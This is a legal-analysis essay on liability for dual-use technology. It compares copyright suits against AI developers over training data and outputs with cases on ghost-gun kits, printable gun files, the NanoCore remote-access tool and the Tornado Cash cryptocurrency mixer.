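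Other rulings from the same federal district point the other way. Lee, a plaintiff without a lawyer, sued over karaoke machines that he said contained his copyrighted songs. eBay apparently removed the listings he complained about, but he also wanted it to keep new ones off the site. *eBay Defeats Contributory Copyright Claim*, a post on Eric Goldman's blog, reports that the court dismissed his claim against eBay in July 2026 and a similar one against YouTube in August. Lee had alleged that YouTube could have removed infringing videos and knowingly left some of them up, but the court said he had not alleged any specific act of encouragement. A well-funded plaintiff may do better, and the post leaves open whether courts will bend the new standard by treating knowledge as evidence of intent.

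The Ninth Circuit's model jury instructions show the same uncertainty. *17.21 Secondary Liability*, revised in June 2026, quotes *Cox* in its commentary, but its text still allows a jury to hold a defendant liable if the defendant knew or had reason to know of the infringement and intentionally "materially contributed" to it. The phrase "materially contributed" comes from the older test that, in Ochoa's reading, the Supreme Court had seemingly just rejected. The Ninth Circuit covers California, where several of the main copyright cases against AI companies are pending.

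If lower courts follow Thomas's opinion closely, contributory copyright law gives companies little reason to keep themselves ignorant. A firm that hosts a model and reads every prompt would be no more exposed to contributory liability than one that published the weights and sees no prompts. *Grecco* restores part of that reason, because a company that can receive notices can be accused of ignoring them. Vicarious liability, which *Cox* did not change, gives companies a separate reason to give up control.

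### AI companies invoke Cox

AI companies began citing the decision within weeks. Nanonoble, a Singapore company that Disney had sued, relied on it in a motion that Robertson describes in *AI companies lean on Cox opinion in seeking dismissal* (2026). Some plaintiffs, including a group of publishers led by Advance Local Media, dropped their contributory infringement claims. Chat GPT Is Eating the World's *Cox Communications decision continues to wipe out contributory infringement claims* predicts that most of the other plaintiffs will drop or lose theirs. A plaintiff who argues that a model is tailored to infringement must account for all the non-infringing works it can make, while inducement requires evidence that the company encouraged infringement.

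Zvi Rosen, a law professor who had supported Sony, was less sure. *Cox ruling in US clouds contributory infringement claims against AI companies* (Ritti and Whitford, 2026) reports his view that such claims were weaker but not dead. In May 2026, two federal judges in California allowed contributory claims against AI companies to proceed, for different reasons.

The first of these rulings came in *Nazemian v. NVIDIA*. Three authors accuse the chipmaker NVIDIA of training language models on pirated copies of their books. They also allege that the NeMo Megatron Framework, a toolkit NVIDIA distributes to customers for building language models, included scripts (small programs) that automatically downloaded a dataset called The Pile and prepared it for training. The Pile allegedly contained about 196,640 books from a pirate library.

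NVIDIA argued that its toolkit, like Cox's internet service, was a general-purpose product with many lawful uses. In its brief, NVIDIA (2026) called the download function an optional configuration that worked only if a user chose to modify a script. It added that the authors had not accused it of marketing the toolkit as a way to obtain copyrighted material.

Judge Jon Tigar rejected both arguments on 5 May. According to the law firm Loeb & Loeb's *Nazemian v. NVIDIA Corporation* (2026), he considered the scripts separately from the toolkit because the plaintiffs' complaint was about the scripts. The plaintiffs alleged that the scripts had no purpose except to speed up infringement, and he found this sufficient to allege that the scripts were tailored to infringement. He also let the inducement claim proceed. He held that advertising is only one example of an inducing act, and that writing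 and distributing code that fetches copyrighted files could be another.

Tigar's reasoning therefore depends heavily on the narrow focus on the scripts. If a tool has no lawful use, supplying it satisfies the tailored route, and on his reasoning may also count as the active encouragement that inducement requires, so the two routes nearly merge. The premise that the scripts have no lawful use is also open to question. The Pile contained material besides the books, and NVIDIA says that it trained one of its own models only on that material. A customer might want the dataset for the same purpose. NVIDIA also could not be liable for its customers' copying if a court decided that the copying was fair use.

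Tigar rejected the authors' vicarious liability claim but let them try again. NVIDIA controlled its own tools, but the authors had not alleged that it could stop customers from obtaining the books elsewhere or using them. He contrasted NVIDIA with a defendant that keeps central control and can block users. The authors had also failed to show that access to The Pile drew customers to NVIDIA. Distributing software for customers to run themselves therefore still helped NVIDIA on the question of control, as it had helped Grokster in 2004.

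### Advertising with other people's characters

The other May ruling resembles *Grokster* much more closely. Disney, Universal and Warner Bros. sued Nanonoble and a Shanghai company, which both operate as MiniMax. MiniMax runs Hailuo AI, a hosted service that makes images and short videos from written prompts, and markets it as a "Hollywood studio in your pocket". According to Loeb & Loeb's *Disney Enterprises, Inc. v. Minimax* (2026), the studios allege that MiniMax filled its advertisements on TikTok, Instagram and WeChat with AI-generated pictures of their characters and paid Instagram users to promote the service with more such pictures. It allegedly continued after the studios sent a letter demanding that it stop. According to the law firm Offit Kurman, MiniMax also sponsored tutorials on making clips such as "Spider-Man and Supergirl kissing in the park".

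Judge Stanley Blumenfeld refused to dismiss the case on 22 May. He held that the studios had plausibly alleged that the defendants took affirmative steps to induce infringement, through advertising that promoted infringing uses. Hailuo can also make lawful videos, but that did not defeat the inducement claim. The defendants' location abroad did not end the case at this stage either, because MiniMax's application to register its name as an American trademark gave the court enough reason to hear it.

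The studios also claim that MiniMax infringes directly when Hailuo produces their characters, and that claim survived too. If it succeeds, MiniMax itself will be the infringer, so the studios will not need to prove what it intended its users to do. Perplexity, which CNN has sued, disputes this theory, arguing that it isn't liable for the automated answers its service gives to users' prompts, according to Law360's *AI Co. Perplexity Moves To Trim CNN Infringement Suit*. Direct liability matters for how companies release models, because a company that hosts a model generates the pictures on its own machines, while one that publishes the weights does not.

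In a case against Meta, Richard Kadrey and other authors say that the company used BitTorrent to download pirated books for training. They say Meta also helped strangers copy the books, because BitTorrent uploads pieces of a file while downloading it. Judge Vince Chhabria allowed them to add a contributory infringement claim on the same day as the *Cox* decision. Ritti and Whitford report that Meta had already described the possibility of uploading as an "inherent characteristic" of BitTorrent. This defence relies on somebody else's design, and its strength may depend on whether Meta could have prevented the uploading.

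The same studios are suing the image generator Midjourney. Midjourney has asked the court to narrow the case because of *Cox*, and the studios answer that the decision leaves claims of intentional promotion intact, according to Law360's *Disney, Warner Fight AI Co.'s Bid To Trim Copyright Case*. PayAuthors' *Magistrate judge approves a protocol* (2026) reports that on 29 September 2026 a magistrate judge approved a procedure for Midjourney to hand over the data it used to train versions 4 to 8 of its models. No court has yet weighed a full record of an AI developer's intentions under the new rule.

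### What counts as the product

Whether a product has substantial lawful uses depends on what the court counts as the product, which could be a whole AI model, one feature, or one fine-tuned version.

Judging the whole model favours developers. Almost any image model can draw many things that nobody owns, so it would pass the Betamax test easily. The Court also treated the Betamax as a single machine. The drawback is that a company could put a piracy tool inside a large toolkit and defend it by pointing to the lawful uses of the other tools.

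Tigar's approach prevents that, and patent law partly supports it, because the rule that Thomas treated as a parallel covers specially made components as well as whole products. But a plaintiff can make nearly any product look bad by describing a small enough part of it. If "the ability to draw Spider-Man" counts as a feature, *Sony* protects very little, because that ability has few obvious lawful uses without the owner's permission.

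One sensible limit would be to judge a part separately only if someone made it separately and could have left it out. NVIDIA's scripts seem to qualify, since the toolkit would presumably still train models without them. A model's ability to draw Spider-Man does not, because it is spread through the same weights that let the model draw everything else. An app button that puts a studio's characters into a user's video would qualify. *Supreme Court Narrows Secondary Copyright Liability in Cox* (2026), by the law firm Arnold & Porter, similarly singles out AI workflows that a company builds specifically for unauthorised reproduction.

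A fine-tuned version fits this limit well because it usually has its own file and an author who chose what to train it on. Someone who fine-tunes an image model on a single cartoon character may have made something with few lawful uses, even though the original model has many. Judging the new version separately would expose that person to liability but not the original developer, which seems fair if the developer had no part in the fine-tuning. This may not help the copyright owner much if the person can be identified only by a username.

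A broad or narrow definition of the product has the opposite effect for inducement. If a court treats Hailuo as one product, as the Ninth Circuit treated Gary Fung's service, advertisements showing Spider-Man could make MiniMax liable when users copy characters it never advertised. MiniMax would then prefer a narrow definition, while NVIDIA would prefer a broad one. Similarly, a developer that promoted version 4 of a model for copying but cleaned up version 5 would want a court to judge each version separately, as the trial judge did in *Grokster*.

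If courts follow Tigar and examine an infringing tool on its own, a company gains nothing by hiding it in a general toolkit. The company may benefit considerably from letting an outsider publish the tool instead, because the tool would then be someone else's product. To hold the company liable for it, a copyright owner would need evidence that the company had encouraged people to make or use it.

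## Gun kits and printable guns: leaving the last step to the user

A company can also leave the last step to its own customers. American law requires a business that sells firearms to obtain a licence, run background checks, keep sales records and put a serial number on every gun. Some companies instead sold kits in which the gun's main structural part was almost finished. They said the kits were not firearms and that none of those duties applied. The buyer finished the part at home and then owned a working gun that no record linked to anyone.

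Kit sellers, like ordinary gun shops, lost control of what they sold. But they also did not know whether the buyer could lawfully own a gun, and the kits had no serial number that would let police trace a gun to its first buyer. People called the guns built from these kits "ghost guns". Police recovered about 45,240 suspected privately made guns from potential crime scenes between 2016 and 2021, according to government figures in TechSpot's *Judge says ATF cannot decide when a piece of 3D-printed plastic legally* (2026). Justice Neil Gorsuch of the U.S. Supreme Court wrote that police had asked the federal government to trace about 1,600 ghost guns in 2017 and more than 19,000 in 2021. These figures include guns that people printed or built from scratch, and some of the growth may reflect police getting better at recognising and reporting them.

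### When an unfinished gun is a gun

In 2022 the Bureau of Alcohol, Tobacco, Firearms and Explosives (ATF), which enforces federal gun law, issued a rule treating some kits and unfinished parts as firearms. Opponents sued, and two lower courts held that the agency had exceeded its powers. In *Bondi v. VanDerStok* (2025), the Supreme Court reversed them 7–2.

The dispute was about how Congress defined "firearm" in 1968. The definition covers a weapon that fires a projectile by means of an explosive, is designed to do so, or "may readily be converted" to do so. It separately covers the weapon's "frame or receiver", the structural part that holds the firing mechanism.

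Gorsuch, writing for the majority, first explained how a box of parts could be a weapon. He reasoned that people often use the name of a finished object for an unfinished one, as when someone calls a flat-packed IKEA box a table. Congress had also listed the starter gun as a weapon, although it fires blanks and needs work before it can shoot a bullet. The Constitutional Accountability Center, which filed a brief supporting the government, argues that Congress chose this wording to stop manufacturers from profiting from gun sales while evading regulation.

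Whether a kit could "readily" become a working gun depended on how much work remained. Gorsuch's main example was a kit from the company Polymer80 that contained every component of a semi-automatic pistol. Someone who had never seen the kit had made a gun from it in 21 minutes. "Really, the kit's name says it all: 'Buy Build Shoot,'" he wrote, as quoted in the Washington Examiner's *Supreme Court upholds Biden-era ATF rule for 'ghost guns'*. He applied similar reasoning to frames and receivers that needed only a little more work.

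He did not decide how much work a kit could leave to the buyer and still be covered by the law. The opponents had challenged the whole rule before ATF applied it to particular products, so the government could win by showing that the rule validly covered some products. The Network for Public Health Law's *Bondi v. VanDerStok* notes that a kit requiring more expertise or special tools might fall outside the law.

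Justice Clarence Thomas argued in dissent that Congress had regulated weapons and their frames or receivers, and that a kit was neither. The Federalist Society's *In Bondi v. VanDerStok, the Supreme Court Missed an Opportunity to Rein* criticizes the ruling on related grounds, arguing that Congress had more than fifty years to add kits to the definition and repeatedly declined. Justice Samuel Alito dissented on procedural grounds, objecting that the majority used a test that made the whole rule very hard to challenge when the parties had not properly argued over whether that test applied.

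Polymer80's duties did not depend on its intent. A seller who cared only about hobbyists would owe the same duties as one who hoped to supply criminals or avoid the law. The kit's name mattered only as evidence of what the product was for. As Justice Brett Kavanaugh pointed out in a concurrence, intent can still matter when the government prosecutes a seller, because some offences require proof that the seller broke the law wilfully.

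The ruling allowed ATF to require the licences, checks, records and serial numbers that the design had avoided, though it did not make kit sellers liable for shootings. These requirements would give sellers some knowledge of their buyers and give police someone to trace. Because the design works by hiding people, requiring these is a more direct answer than years of litigation over emails.

The weakness of ATF's rule is its uncertain boundary. In August 2026 Reed O'Connor, the Texas judge who had struck down the rule in the original case, held key parts of it unconstitutional. ATF weighs eight factors, including time, expertise, equipment and expense, to decide when a piece of metal or plastic has become a firearm, and O'Connor thought they left people guessing. He also held that the rule violated the right to bear arms. His order protects only the gun company Defense Distributed and members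 of the Second Amendment Foundation, a gun-rights group, TechSpot reports. *VanDerStok* did not settle these questions because it concerned only the powers Congress had given ATF.

### Helping criminals without joining them

Making a supplier pay damages for a shooting requires a different kind of law. The usual claim is aiding and abetting, but the Supreme Court has recently made that claim hard to bring against companies that sell the same thing to everyone.

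An Islamic State (ISIS) gunman killed 39 people at the Reina nightclub in Istanbul on New Year's Day 2017. The family of Nawras Alassaf, one of the victims, sued Twitter, Facebook and Google under a law that lets American victims of international terrorism sue anyone who knowingly gives substantial help to the attackers. According to Midpage's *Twitter, Inc. v. Taamneh*, the family alleged that the companies knew ISIS used their platforms, that their recommendation algorithms spread its content, and that Google shared advertising revenue from some ISIS videos.

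The Supreme Court unanimously rejected the family's claim against the platforms in 2023. Willamette Law Online's *Twitter, Inc. v. Taamneh* (2023) quotes Justice Thomas's definition of aiding and abetting as "conscious, voluntary, and culpable participation in another's wrongdoing". He drew on a 1983 case in which a woman who kept a burglar's books was held liable for a murder he committed during a burglary. She was not there, but she had knowingly helped run his criminal business for years. The platforms, by contrast, had treated ISIS like any other user. Their algorithms matched all content to people who might want it, and the family could not connect the companies' services to the Reina attack in particular.

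Thomas acknowledged that a company might be liable in other cases, such as if it provided a routine service in an unusual way or sold a terrorist group something so dangerous that the sale itself amounted to helping with an attack. Guns are more dangerous than social media accounts, so Mexico's lawsuit against the American gun industry looked like a better test.

Mexico accused the manufacturers of ignoring dealers who sold to traffickers and of choosing not to restrict bulk sales. It also complained that they made military-style rifles that the cartels liked, gave some pistols Spanish names such as "Super El Jefe", and used serial numbers that criminals could remove.

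In *Smith & Wesson v. Mexico* (2025), Justice Elena Kagan accepted that the manufacturers might know about some illegal sales. But Mexico had not identified particular illegal sales that the manufacturers had assisted, so it needed to show that they assisted the trade much more systematically. It had not identified the criminal dealers. Most of the manufacturers' sales went to wholesalers, and nothing suggested that the manufacturers gave rogue dealers special treatment. The Volokh Conspiracy's *S. Ct. Unanimously Rejects Mexico's Lawsuit Against Smith & Wesson* (2025) highlights Kagan's statement that a manufacturer does not become an accomplice of independent shops by failing to make them obey the law.

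Justice Kagan reasoned that many ordinary Americans lawfully buy military-style rifles, and that pistols with Spanish names may appeal to law-abiding Hispanic customers as well as to cartels. She treated the failure to use serial numbers that nobody could remove as another omission. On this approach, a feature that appeals to lawful customers is weak evidence of design intent, and most product features appeal to some lawful customers. StreamCast's campaign to win over Napster's users was different because it targeted people StreamCast expected to infringe.

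The stage of the case also mattered. The studios suing StreamCast had obtained its internal emails before the Supreme Court ruled. Mexico lost on its complaint, before it could demand the manufacturers' documents. If a manufacturer had a memo recommending a pistol for its appeal to cartels, Mexico would probably never have seen it. A rule that depends on purpose is much weaker if victims must produce good evidence of purpose before a court lets them look for it.

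The long chain of wholesalers and dealers clearly helped the manufacturers too, and Justice Sonia Sotomayor relied on the comparison in her *Cox* concurrence. But many industries sell through wholesalers for ordinary commercial reasons, so the chain alone is poor evidence that the manufacturers meant to distance themselves from crime.

### The gun makers' shield

Mexico had to prove aiding and abetting because Congress had blocked its simpler claims. The Protection of Lawful Commerce in Arms Act of 2005 bars most civil suits against gun makers and sellers over other people's criminal use of their products. *Supreme Court Blocks Mexico's Gun Lawsuit* (Obermeier, Faucette and Nolette, 2025) explains that Congress passed the act after a wave of such lawsuits.

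The exception that Mexico tried to use applies when a company knowingly breaks a law on the sale or marketing of guns and the violation is a proximate (sufficiently direct) cause of the harm. Mexico argued that the manufacturers had broken such laws by aiding dealers' illegal sales. Justice Ketanji Brown Jackson thought Mexico's case failed at an earlier point, writing that Mexico had not tied its claims to particular violations and was really complaining about practices that legislatures had declined to ban (Howe, 2025, *Justices reject Mexico's suit against gun manufacturers*).

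Other exceptions allow lawsuits for breach of contract or warranty, and against a seller who supplies a gun to someone likely to misuse it. A person can also sue over a defective gun, but generally not if someone fired it deliberately while committing a crime. This rules out most claims that a safer design would have prevented a shooting.

Lawsuits over marketing have been more successful. Families of children and staff killed at Sandy Hook Elementary School in 2012 argued that Remington, whose rifle the gunman used, had advertised it for illegal violence. The Connecticut Supreme Court let them proceed in 2019 under a state law on unfair trade practices, and the case settled for $73 million in 2022. *NRA, SAF Urge SCOTUS to Take Up Daniel Defense Case* (Knighton, 2026) reports that the rifle maker Daniel Defense, supported by the National Rifle Association, has asked the U.S. Supreme Court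 to stop a similar lawsuit over its advertising. The justices were due to discuss whether to take the case at their conference on 4 December 2026 (Supreme Court docket, 2026).

Purpose matters more in these cases than in *VanDerStok*, because the plaintiffs rely on what a company told buyers its product was for. The liability shield covers only guns, ammunition and their components, so someone suing an AI developer could bring an ordinary negligence claim without fitting it into one of the shield's exceptions.

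### Publishing the gun as a file

Defense Distributed went a step further than the kit sellers by publishing computer files that let someone with a 3D printer make the Liberator, a single-shot plastic pistol without a serial number. According to the company's request for Supreme Court review, *Petition for a Writ of Certiorari* (Blackman and Flores, 2026), the company put files online in 2012 and 2013, and again briefly in 2018, and people downloaded them millions of times.

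Publishing files for a printable gun is the closest of the gun cases to publishing a model's weights. The publisher cannot recall a downloaded copy or see what anyone does with it, and the user needs no further help. But the original publisher is publicly known, as with most open-weight models.

In July 2018 New Jersey's attorney general threatened to sue unless the company stopped publishing the files for the state's residents. That November the state made it a crime to distribute such files to people in New Jersey who are not licensed or registered gun manufacturers. The company took the files off its website and for a few months mailed them to customers on memory cards and USB drives. Since 2020 it has sent them through encrypted online transfers and screened out people in New Jersey who lack a federal firearms licence. The company could evidently exercise some control over who received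 the files once it had a reason to, although screening does not affect copies already in circulation.

The company and the Second Amendment Foundation argue that the files are speech protected by the First Amendment to the U.S. Constitution. In *Defense Distributed; Second Amendment Foundation, Inc. v. Attorney General of New Jersey*, Judge Cheryl Krause (2026) of the Third Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers New Jersey, rejected the claim that all code is speech. She noted that nobody has a constitutional right to rob a bank, even if doing so may be an excellent way to teach bank robbery. Whether the First Amendment covers a piece of code depends on its technical form, how people use it, who is communicating with whom, its purpose, and what, if anything, it communicates.

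Krause did not decide whether gun files pass that test. The company had described its files so vaguely that she could not tell which ones the New Jersey law covered or whether those files expressed anything, and it had turned down a chance to add detail. *In Groundbreaking Decision, Third Circuit Finds No Constitutional Barrier to Regulating Distribution*, from the gun-control group Everytown Law, treats the decision as confirmation that states may restrict these files. That overstates the ruling, because a better-drafted complaint could still succeed. Bloomberg Law's *Ghost Gun Coding-as-Speech Loss Holds Line on Tech Regulation* (2026) even suggests that the ruling improved technology companies' chances of winning protection for their code.

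In their petition, Blackman and Flores argue that the files make nothing automatically, because producing a gun also takes software, equipment, materials and human judgement. They want courts to accept first that this kind of code is speech, and to consider what it can do only when weighing the government's reasons for regulating it. New Jersey filed its opposition on 25 November 2026, and the petition was still pending at the start of December, according to the Supreme Court docket for *Defense Distributed, et al. v. Jennifer Davenport, Attorney General of New Jersey* (2026).

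A file of model weights also does nothing until somebody runs it. Hardly anyone can read weights the way a programmer reads code, so a developer might struggle to show that they communicate ideas. The developer would have a stronger case if it had released the weights for researchers to study. Under Krause's test, evidence of design intent could therefore help a developer defend a release as well as help a plaintiff attack it.

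California officials are relying more on how companies promote their products. In February 2026 the state and San Francisco sued Gatalog, a group of websites and people that allegedly distributed code for printing guns unlawfully. The California Attorney General's *People v. The Gatalog Foundation, Inc., et al* also accuses the defendants of "promoting and facilitating" the unlawful manufacture of guns.

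In October San Diego County sued Polymaker, which makes plastic filament for 3D printers. The county alleges that Polymaker made a "strategic business choice" to market filament to Californians for building illegal weapons, according to Sharp (2026) in *New California ghost gun lawsuit takes aim at company that sells 3-D*. Polymaker did not respond to Sharp's requests for comment. Filament is clearly a dual-use tool, and it would be absurd for a rule to treat every spool as an unfinished gun. If the county can prove its allegations, Polymaker's marketing would distinguish it from other companies selling much the same plastic.

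### Is a model an unfinished product?

The stranger who fine-tuned an image model to draw naked bodies needed perhaps a weekend, while the original developer may have spent months and millions of dollars on training. By the measures ATF uses for kits, such as time, expertise and expense, the finishing step was small. The developer might say that it released only a model, which somebody else turned into a tool for making fake nudes. Polymer80's defenders made much the same argument about guns, but the Supreme Court did not accept that leaving some work to the buyer was enough to keep a kit from counting as a firearm.

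How well the comparison fits depends on how much the stranger had to do. If the model could already draw realistic naked bodies and the stranger only removed a restraint, the model resembled a nearly finished frame, but if the stranger had to teach it anatomy from thousands of photographs, it was closer to a block of metal that someone could machine into a frame.

Each buyer of a gun kit has to complete a separate gun, but one person can also finish a model for everyone else by fine-tuning it and sharing copies. A test for models would therefore have to consider what the most capable person likely to try could do, since a man who wants a fake nude of his colleague may use one of those copies without fine-tuning anything himself.

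The comparison fails because a general image model has many more lawful uses than a gun kit. Polymer80's kit was useful for little besides making a pistol. An image model can become a tool for illustrators, a medical aid or a source of fake nudes, and each may take about the same amount of further training. If the law treated a model as whatever it could readily become, nearly every open-weight image model would count as a tool for abuse.

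Before *VanDerStok*, Congress had already decided what firearm sellers must do, so the Court only had to decide which products counted as firearms. For AI models, lawmakers would first have to decide which finished versions carry duties and who owes them. They would also need a clearer boundary than "readily", perhaps a measure of computing power like the one in European Union guidance on people who modify models.

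The comparison with gun kits would fit a narrower AI product better. Suppose a company trained a model mainly on nude photographs, added a filter that users could easily remove, and sold it as an ordinary drawing program. The model would have few uses besides making nude images, and the company's customers would have about as little left to do as Polymer80's did.

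## Software authors prosecuted for their users' crimes: NanoCore, Tornado Cash and Samourai Wallet

Grokster and LimeWire paid money over their users' copying, but a software author whose users break into computers or launder stolen funds can go to prison. Prosecutors have brought such cases against people who kept very different amounts of control over their software. One programmer could switch off any customer's copy, while another group had made its program impossible for anyone to stop, including themselves.

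### NanoCore and the hackers' forum

Taylor Huddleston, a self-taught programmer living in a trailer in Arkansas, began writing NanoCore in late 2012. It was a remote administration tool, which lets a user operate one computer from another. Once it was installed on a Windows machine, the user could watch the screen, open files, turn on the webcam, record keystrokes and download stored passwords. The Daily Beast's *FBI Arrests Hacker Who Hacked No One* reports that he charged $25 and hoped to sell to schools, support firms and worried parents. Commercial products such as GoToMyPC did some of the same things.

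Huddleston announced NanoCore on HackForums, a site with boards on gaming, coding and breaking into computers, and many of his customers came there for the hacking. *Man Sentenced for Developing and Distributing Prolific Malware* (U.S. Attorney's Office, Eastern District of Virginia, 2018) reports that they used NanoCore to infect or try to infect more than 100,000 computers. Prosecutors charged Huddleston with conspiracy and with aiding and abetting computer intrusions, though nobody accused him of hacking anyone himself.

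He seemed to have a better defence than most suppliers. He had also written Net Seal, a licensing program that let him disable a customer's copy, and he told The Daily Beast that he used it whenever he saw evidence of hacking. He posted warnings, and he changed NanoCore's control panel to display the licence number so that he could identify people who made tutorials on infecting strangers' machines. He also removed the functions for stealing passwords and recording keystrokes, and customers complained that nobody wanted the tool without them. Cox's much weaker efforts against piracy counted in its favour at the Supreme Court.

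The evidence against Huddleston concerned where he sold the program and whom he did business with. He marketed NanoCore only on HackForums, according to KrebsOnSecurity (2018), the security journalist Brian Krebs's site, and the indictment named the forum eight times. He had also supplied Net Seal to Zachary Shames, a college student who sold a keystroke logger called Limitless and had already pleaded guilty. The indictment, quoted in KrebsOnSecurity (2017), alleged that Shames made at least a thousand payments to Huddleston, and that the two men distributed Limitless to more than 3,000 people, who used it to enter over 16,000 computers. Allison Nixon, a researcher at the security firm Flashpoint, told Krebs that Huddleston's business could not have earned nearly as much on a forum without criminals. If she was right, he resembled the company in the second memo, which would lose its market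 if the misuse stopped.

Huddleston pleaded guilty in July 2017, so no jury weighed his warnings against the evidence about his customers. He admitted that he had "acted with the purpose of furthering these unauthorized computer intrusions", and in February 2018 a judge sentenced him to 33 months in prison. His admission would satisfy almost any version of the inducement rule. But it is poor evidence of what a trial would have found, because a defendant facing up to ten years has good reason to accept the prosecutors' wording. Mark Rumold, a lawyer at the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, had thought the government might struggle to convict him.

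Huddleston complained that hackers had also used TeamViewer and VNC, two established remote-access products, yet FBI agents had not turned up at their makers' offices with guns drawn. Readers of Krebs's article made the same comparison with Metasploit, a toolkit of ready-made attacks that security professionals use to test their clients' defences. Prosecutors had not prosecuted its makers, although it is more openly a tool for breaking in than NanoCore was.

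That difference comes largely from the customers rather than the code. Metasploit's makers could point to a whole profession of security testers, who work with the permission of whoever owns the computers. Huddleston could point only to the schools and parents he had hoped would buy his software. This is somewhat unfair, since a lone programmer with no sales staff will sell wherever people already know him, and Huddleston had been on HackForums since 2009. But he stayed for years after learning what his customers wanted.

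James Grimmelmann, the Cornell law professor who co-wrote *Talkin' 'Bout AI Generation*, told The Daily Beast that criminal liability for a dual-use technology usually requires a clear intent to promote the criminal use. He also suspected that prosecutors were going after people they could find instead of anonymous hackers. Justice Souter had made a similar practical point in *Grokster*, a civil case in which the defendants risked losing money.

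### How a mixer works

Huddleston kept a switch and used it. The developers of Tornado Cash, a service for hiding the trail of cryptocurrency payments, gave theirs away.

The blockchain, a public ledger, records every payment in a cryptocurrency such as Ether, including the sender's address, the recipient's address and the amount. It doesn't name the people behind the addresses, but anyone who learns who owns an address can always look up that person's other payments from it. A mixer hides the link between sender and recipient. Willett (2024), in *Van Loon v. Department of the Treasury*, explains how Tornado Cash does this.

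A user sends a fixed sum, say 100 Ether, to a pool that holds other people's deposits of exactly the same size, and receives a secret key. The user later uses the key to withdraw 100 Ether to a new address. The ledger shows both payments but nothing that connects them. The user's privacy depends on how many other people have used the pool. With only one depositor, an observer can match the withdrawal to its deposit with certainty. If five people have each deposited 100 Ether and the timing provides no clues, the observer has a one-in-five chance of matching them correctly.

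The user must pay a network fee from the fresh address before it can receive the money, but funding it from an old address would recreate the link. Outsiders called relayers, who never hold the deposit, therefore pay the fee and deduct it from the withdrawal, along with a charge of their own.

The pools are "smart contracts", programs stored on the blockchain that run automatically when somebody sends them money or a valid key. At first the developers, who included Roman Storm, Alexey Pertsev and Roman Semenov, could update these programs. They gave up that power in 2020 in what they called a "trusted setup ceremony", with more than 1,100 participants. At least twenty contracts, including the pools, became permanently immutable, so nobody can change, remove or switch them off.

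Depositors have an honest reason to want a pool that nobody can change, because an operator who can rewrite a pool might do so to steal what is inside. The developers also kept more control than the ceremony suggests. They later created a register of relayers on a contract that could still be changed, and it collected fees for people who held and locked up a digital token called TORN. Holders could vote on new projects and optional features, but not on the pools.

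### Sanctions on software that nobody owns

In August 2022 the U.S. Treasury put Tornado Cash on its sanctions list, which barred Americans from dealing with it. The Treasury said people had used the service to launder more than $7 billion since 2019, including $455 million allegedly stolen by North Korean hackers (WorldECR, 2025). Six users sued. One had donated to Ukraine's war effort and feared that Russian hackers would trace the gift to him. Another had discovered that someone had linked his cryptocurrency to his physical address.

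The sanctions statute lets the president block "property" in which a foreigner has an interest. In November 2024 a three-judge panel of the Fifth Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers Texas, held that the immutable contracts were not property. Judge Don Willett wrote for the panel that nobody could own the contracts because nobody could keep others from using them. Even the North Korean hackers could still withdraw their money while the sanctions were in force.

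The Treasury's lawyers also argued that each pool was a contract. The trial judge had compared the pools to a vending machine, which makes a standing offer to anyone with coins. Willett answered that a contract needs two parties and the pools had no one on the other side, whereas a vending machine has an owner who can restock or unplug it. The lawyers also called the pools a service, but Willett thought they were a tool that people used in performing one.

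Willett's ruling did not depend on why the developers had given up control. The pools would have been equally ownerless whether they held the ceremony to reassure depositors or to put the software beyond any government's reach. The seller's duties in the gun-kit ruling did not depend on intent either, but in that case the design failed to avoid them. Willett acknowledged the "real-world downsides" and said that only Congress could fix the statute. He also confined his ruling to the immutable contracts. A contract that somebody can still alter looks much more like the vending machine in his comparison.

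The government went further than the ruling required. On 21 March 2025 it took Tornado Cash off the sanctions list, according to the U.S. Department of the Treasury's *Notice* (2025) to the trial court. Steptoe's *Weekly Sanctions Update* (2025) quotes the official reason, a review of "novel legal and policy issues" that arise when the government sanctions activity in evolving technology. The removal covered the website as well as the contracts but left Semenov on the list, according to DeFi Education Fund's *Treasury Department Officially Delists Sanctions on Tornado Cash* (2025).

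### Pertsev's conviction

Six months before Willett's ruling, Dutch judges had reached a very different conclusion about the same surrender of control. In May 2024 they convicted Pertsev of money laundering and sentenced him to five years and four months. He had told them that he wanted to give people privacy, that users were responsible for their own conduct, and that the design made it impossible for him to prevent abuse. The judges replied that he and his co-founders had chosen the design. If he had wanted the power to act against abuse, he should have built it in, according to the District Court of Oost-Brabant's *Developer of Tornado Cash gets jail sentence for laundering billions of dollars*.

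Alexey Pertsev belonged to chat groups that discussed thefts of Ether and the arrival of stolen money in Tornado Cash. He kept improving the software until his arrest in August 2022, and each improvement made users harder to trace. When victims and investigators contacted him, he told them he could do nothing. The judges concluded from this that he had accepted the risk of obvious criminal use. They did not need to find that he wanted criminals as customers, so this standard is easier for prosecutors to meet than inducement.

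The scale of the abuse also mattered, but estimates of it differ. The judges attributed $1.2 billion in laundered Ether to 36 thefts, or $2.2 billion under looser criteria. The Treasury's figure was $7 billion.

The judges also held that Tornado Cash was not merely an instrument for its users, because the software itself did the concealing. Willett called the same pools a tool. One court was applying laundering law and the other property law, so their rulings do not strictly conflict. But the description matters for an author, because if a court treats the program as committing the crime, its author is nearly a direct actor and the limits on secondary liability hardly apply.

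Judith de Boer, Pertsev's lawyer on appeal, told a conference that nobody storms a car maker's office because a criminal escaped in one of its cars (DeFi Education Fund, *Can Code Commit a Crime?*, 2026). She also asked whether someone who cannot change a piece of code must answer for its use "in eternity".

That second argument is a strong objection to the "built it in" reasoning. Taken literally, the judges' view would make a programmer who published the pools in 2020 and never touched the project again responsible for a theft in 2022. The argument helps Pertsev less, because he kept working on the project. An appeal court could uphold his conviction on the narrower ground that he went on strengthening the product while he read about the thefts. DeFi Education Fund, which campaigns for cryptocurrency developers, says the Dutch authorities released him in early 2025 to prepare his appeal.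 In mid-2026 the hearing still had no date, and the conference's moderator hoped it would take place in 2027.

### Storm's split verdict

In August 2025 a federal jury in New York convicted Storm of conspiring to operate an unlicensed money transmitting business. The jurors could not agree on the charges of conspiring to launder money and conspiring to evade sanctions, according to DL News' *Roman Storm defends Tornado Cash operation as judge weighs acquittal*.

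Storm's conviction depends on what he knew, as Pertsev's does, although the name of the offence suggests a missing permit. By the time of the trial, prosecutors had dropped their claim that he should have registered the business and were relying on a part of the statute that covers moving money known to come from crime. The conviction also depends on whether someone can "transmit" money that he never holds. Storm's lawyers say it was lawful to work on a mixer that never takes custody of its users' funds, while prosecutors say he profited from laundering, according to The Defiant's *Tornado Cash Developer Roman Storm Awaits Judge's Ruling on Acquittal Bid*.

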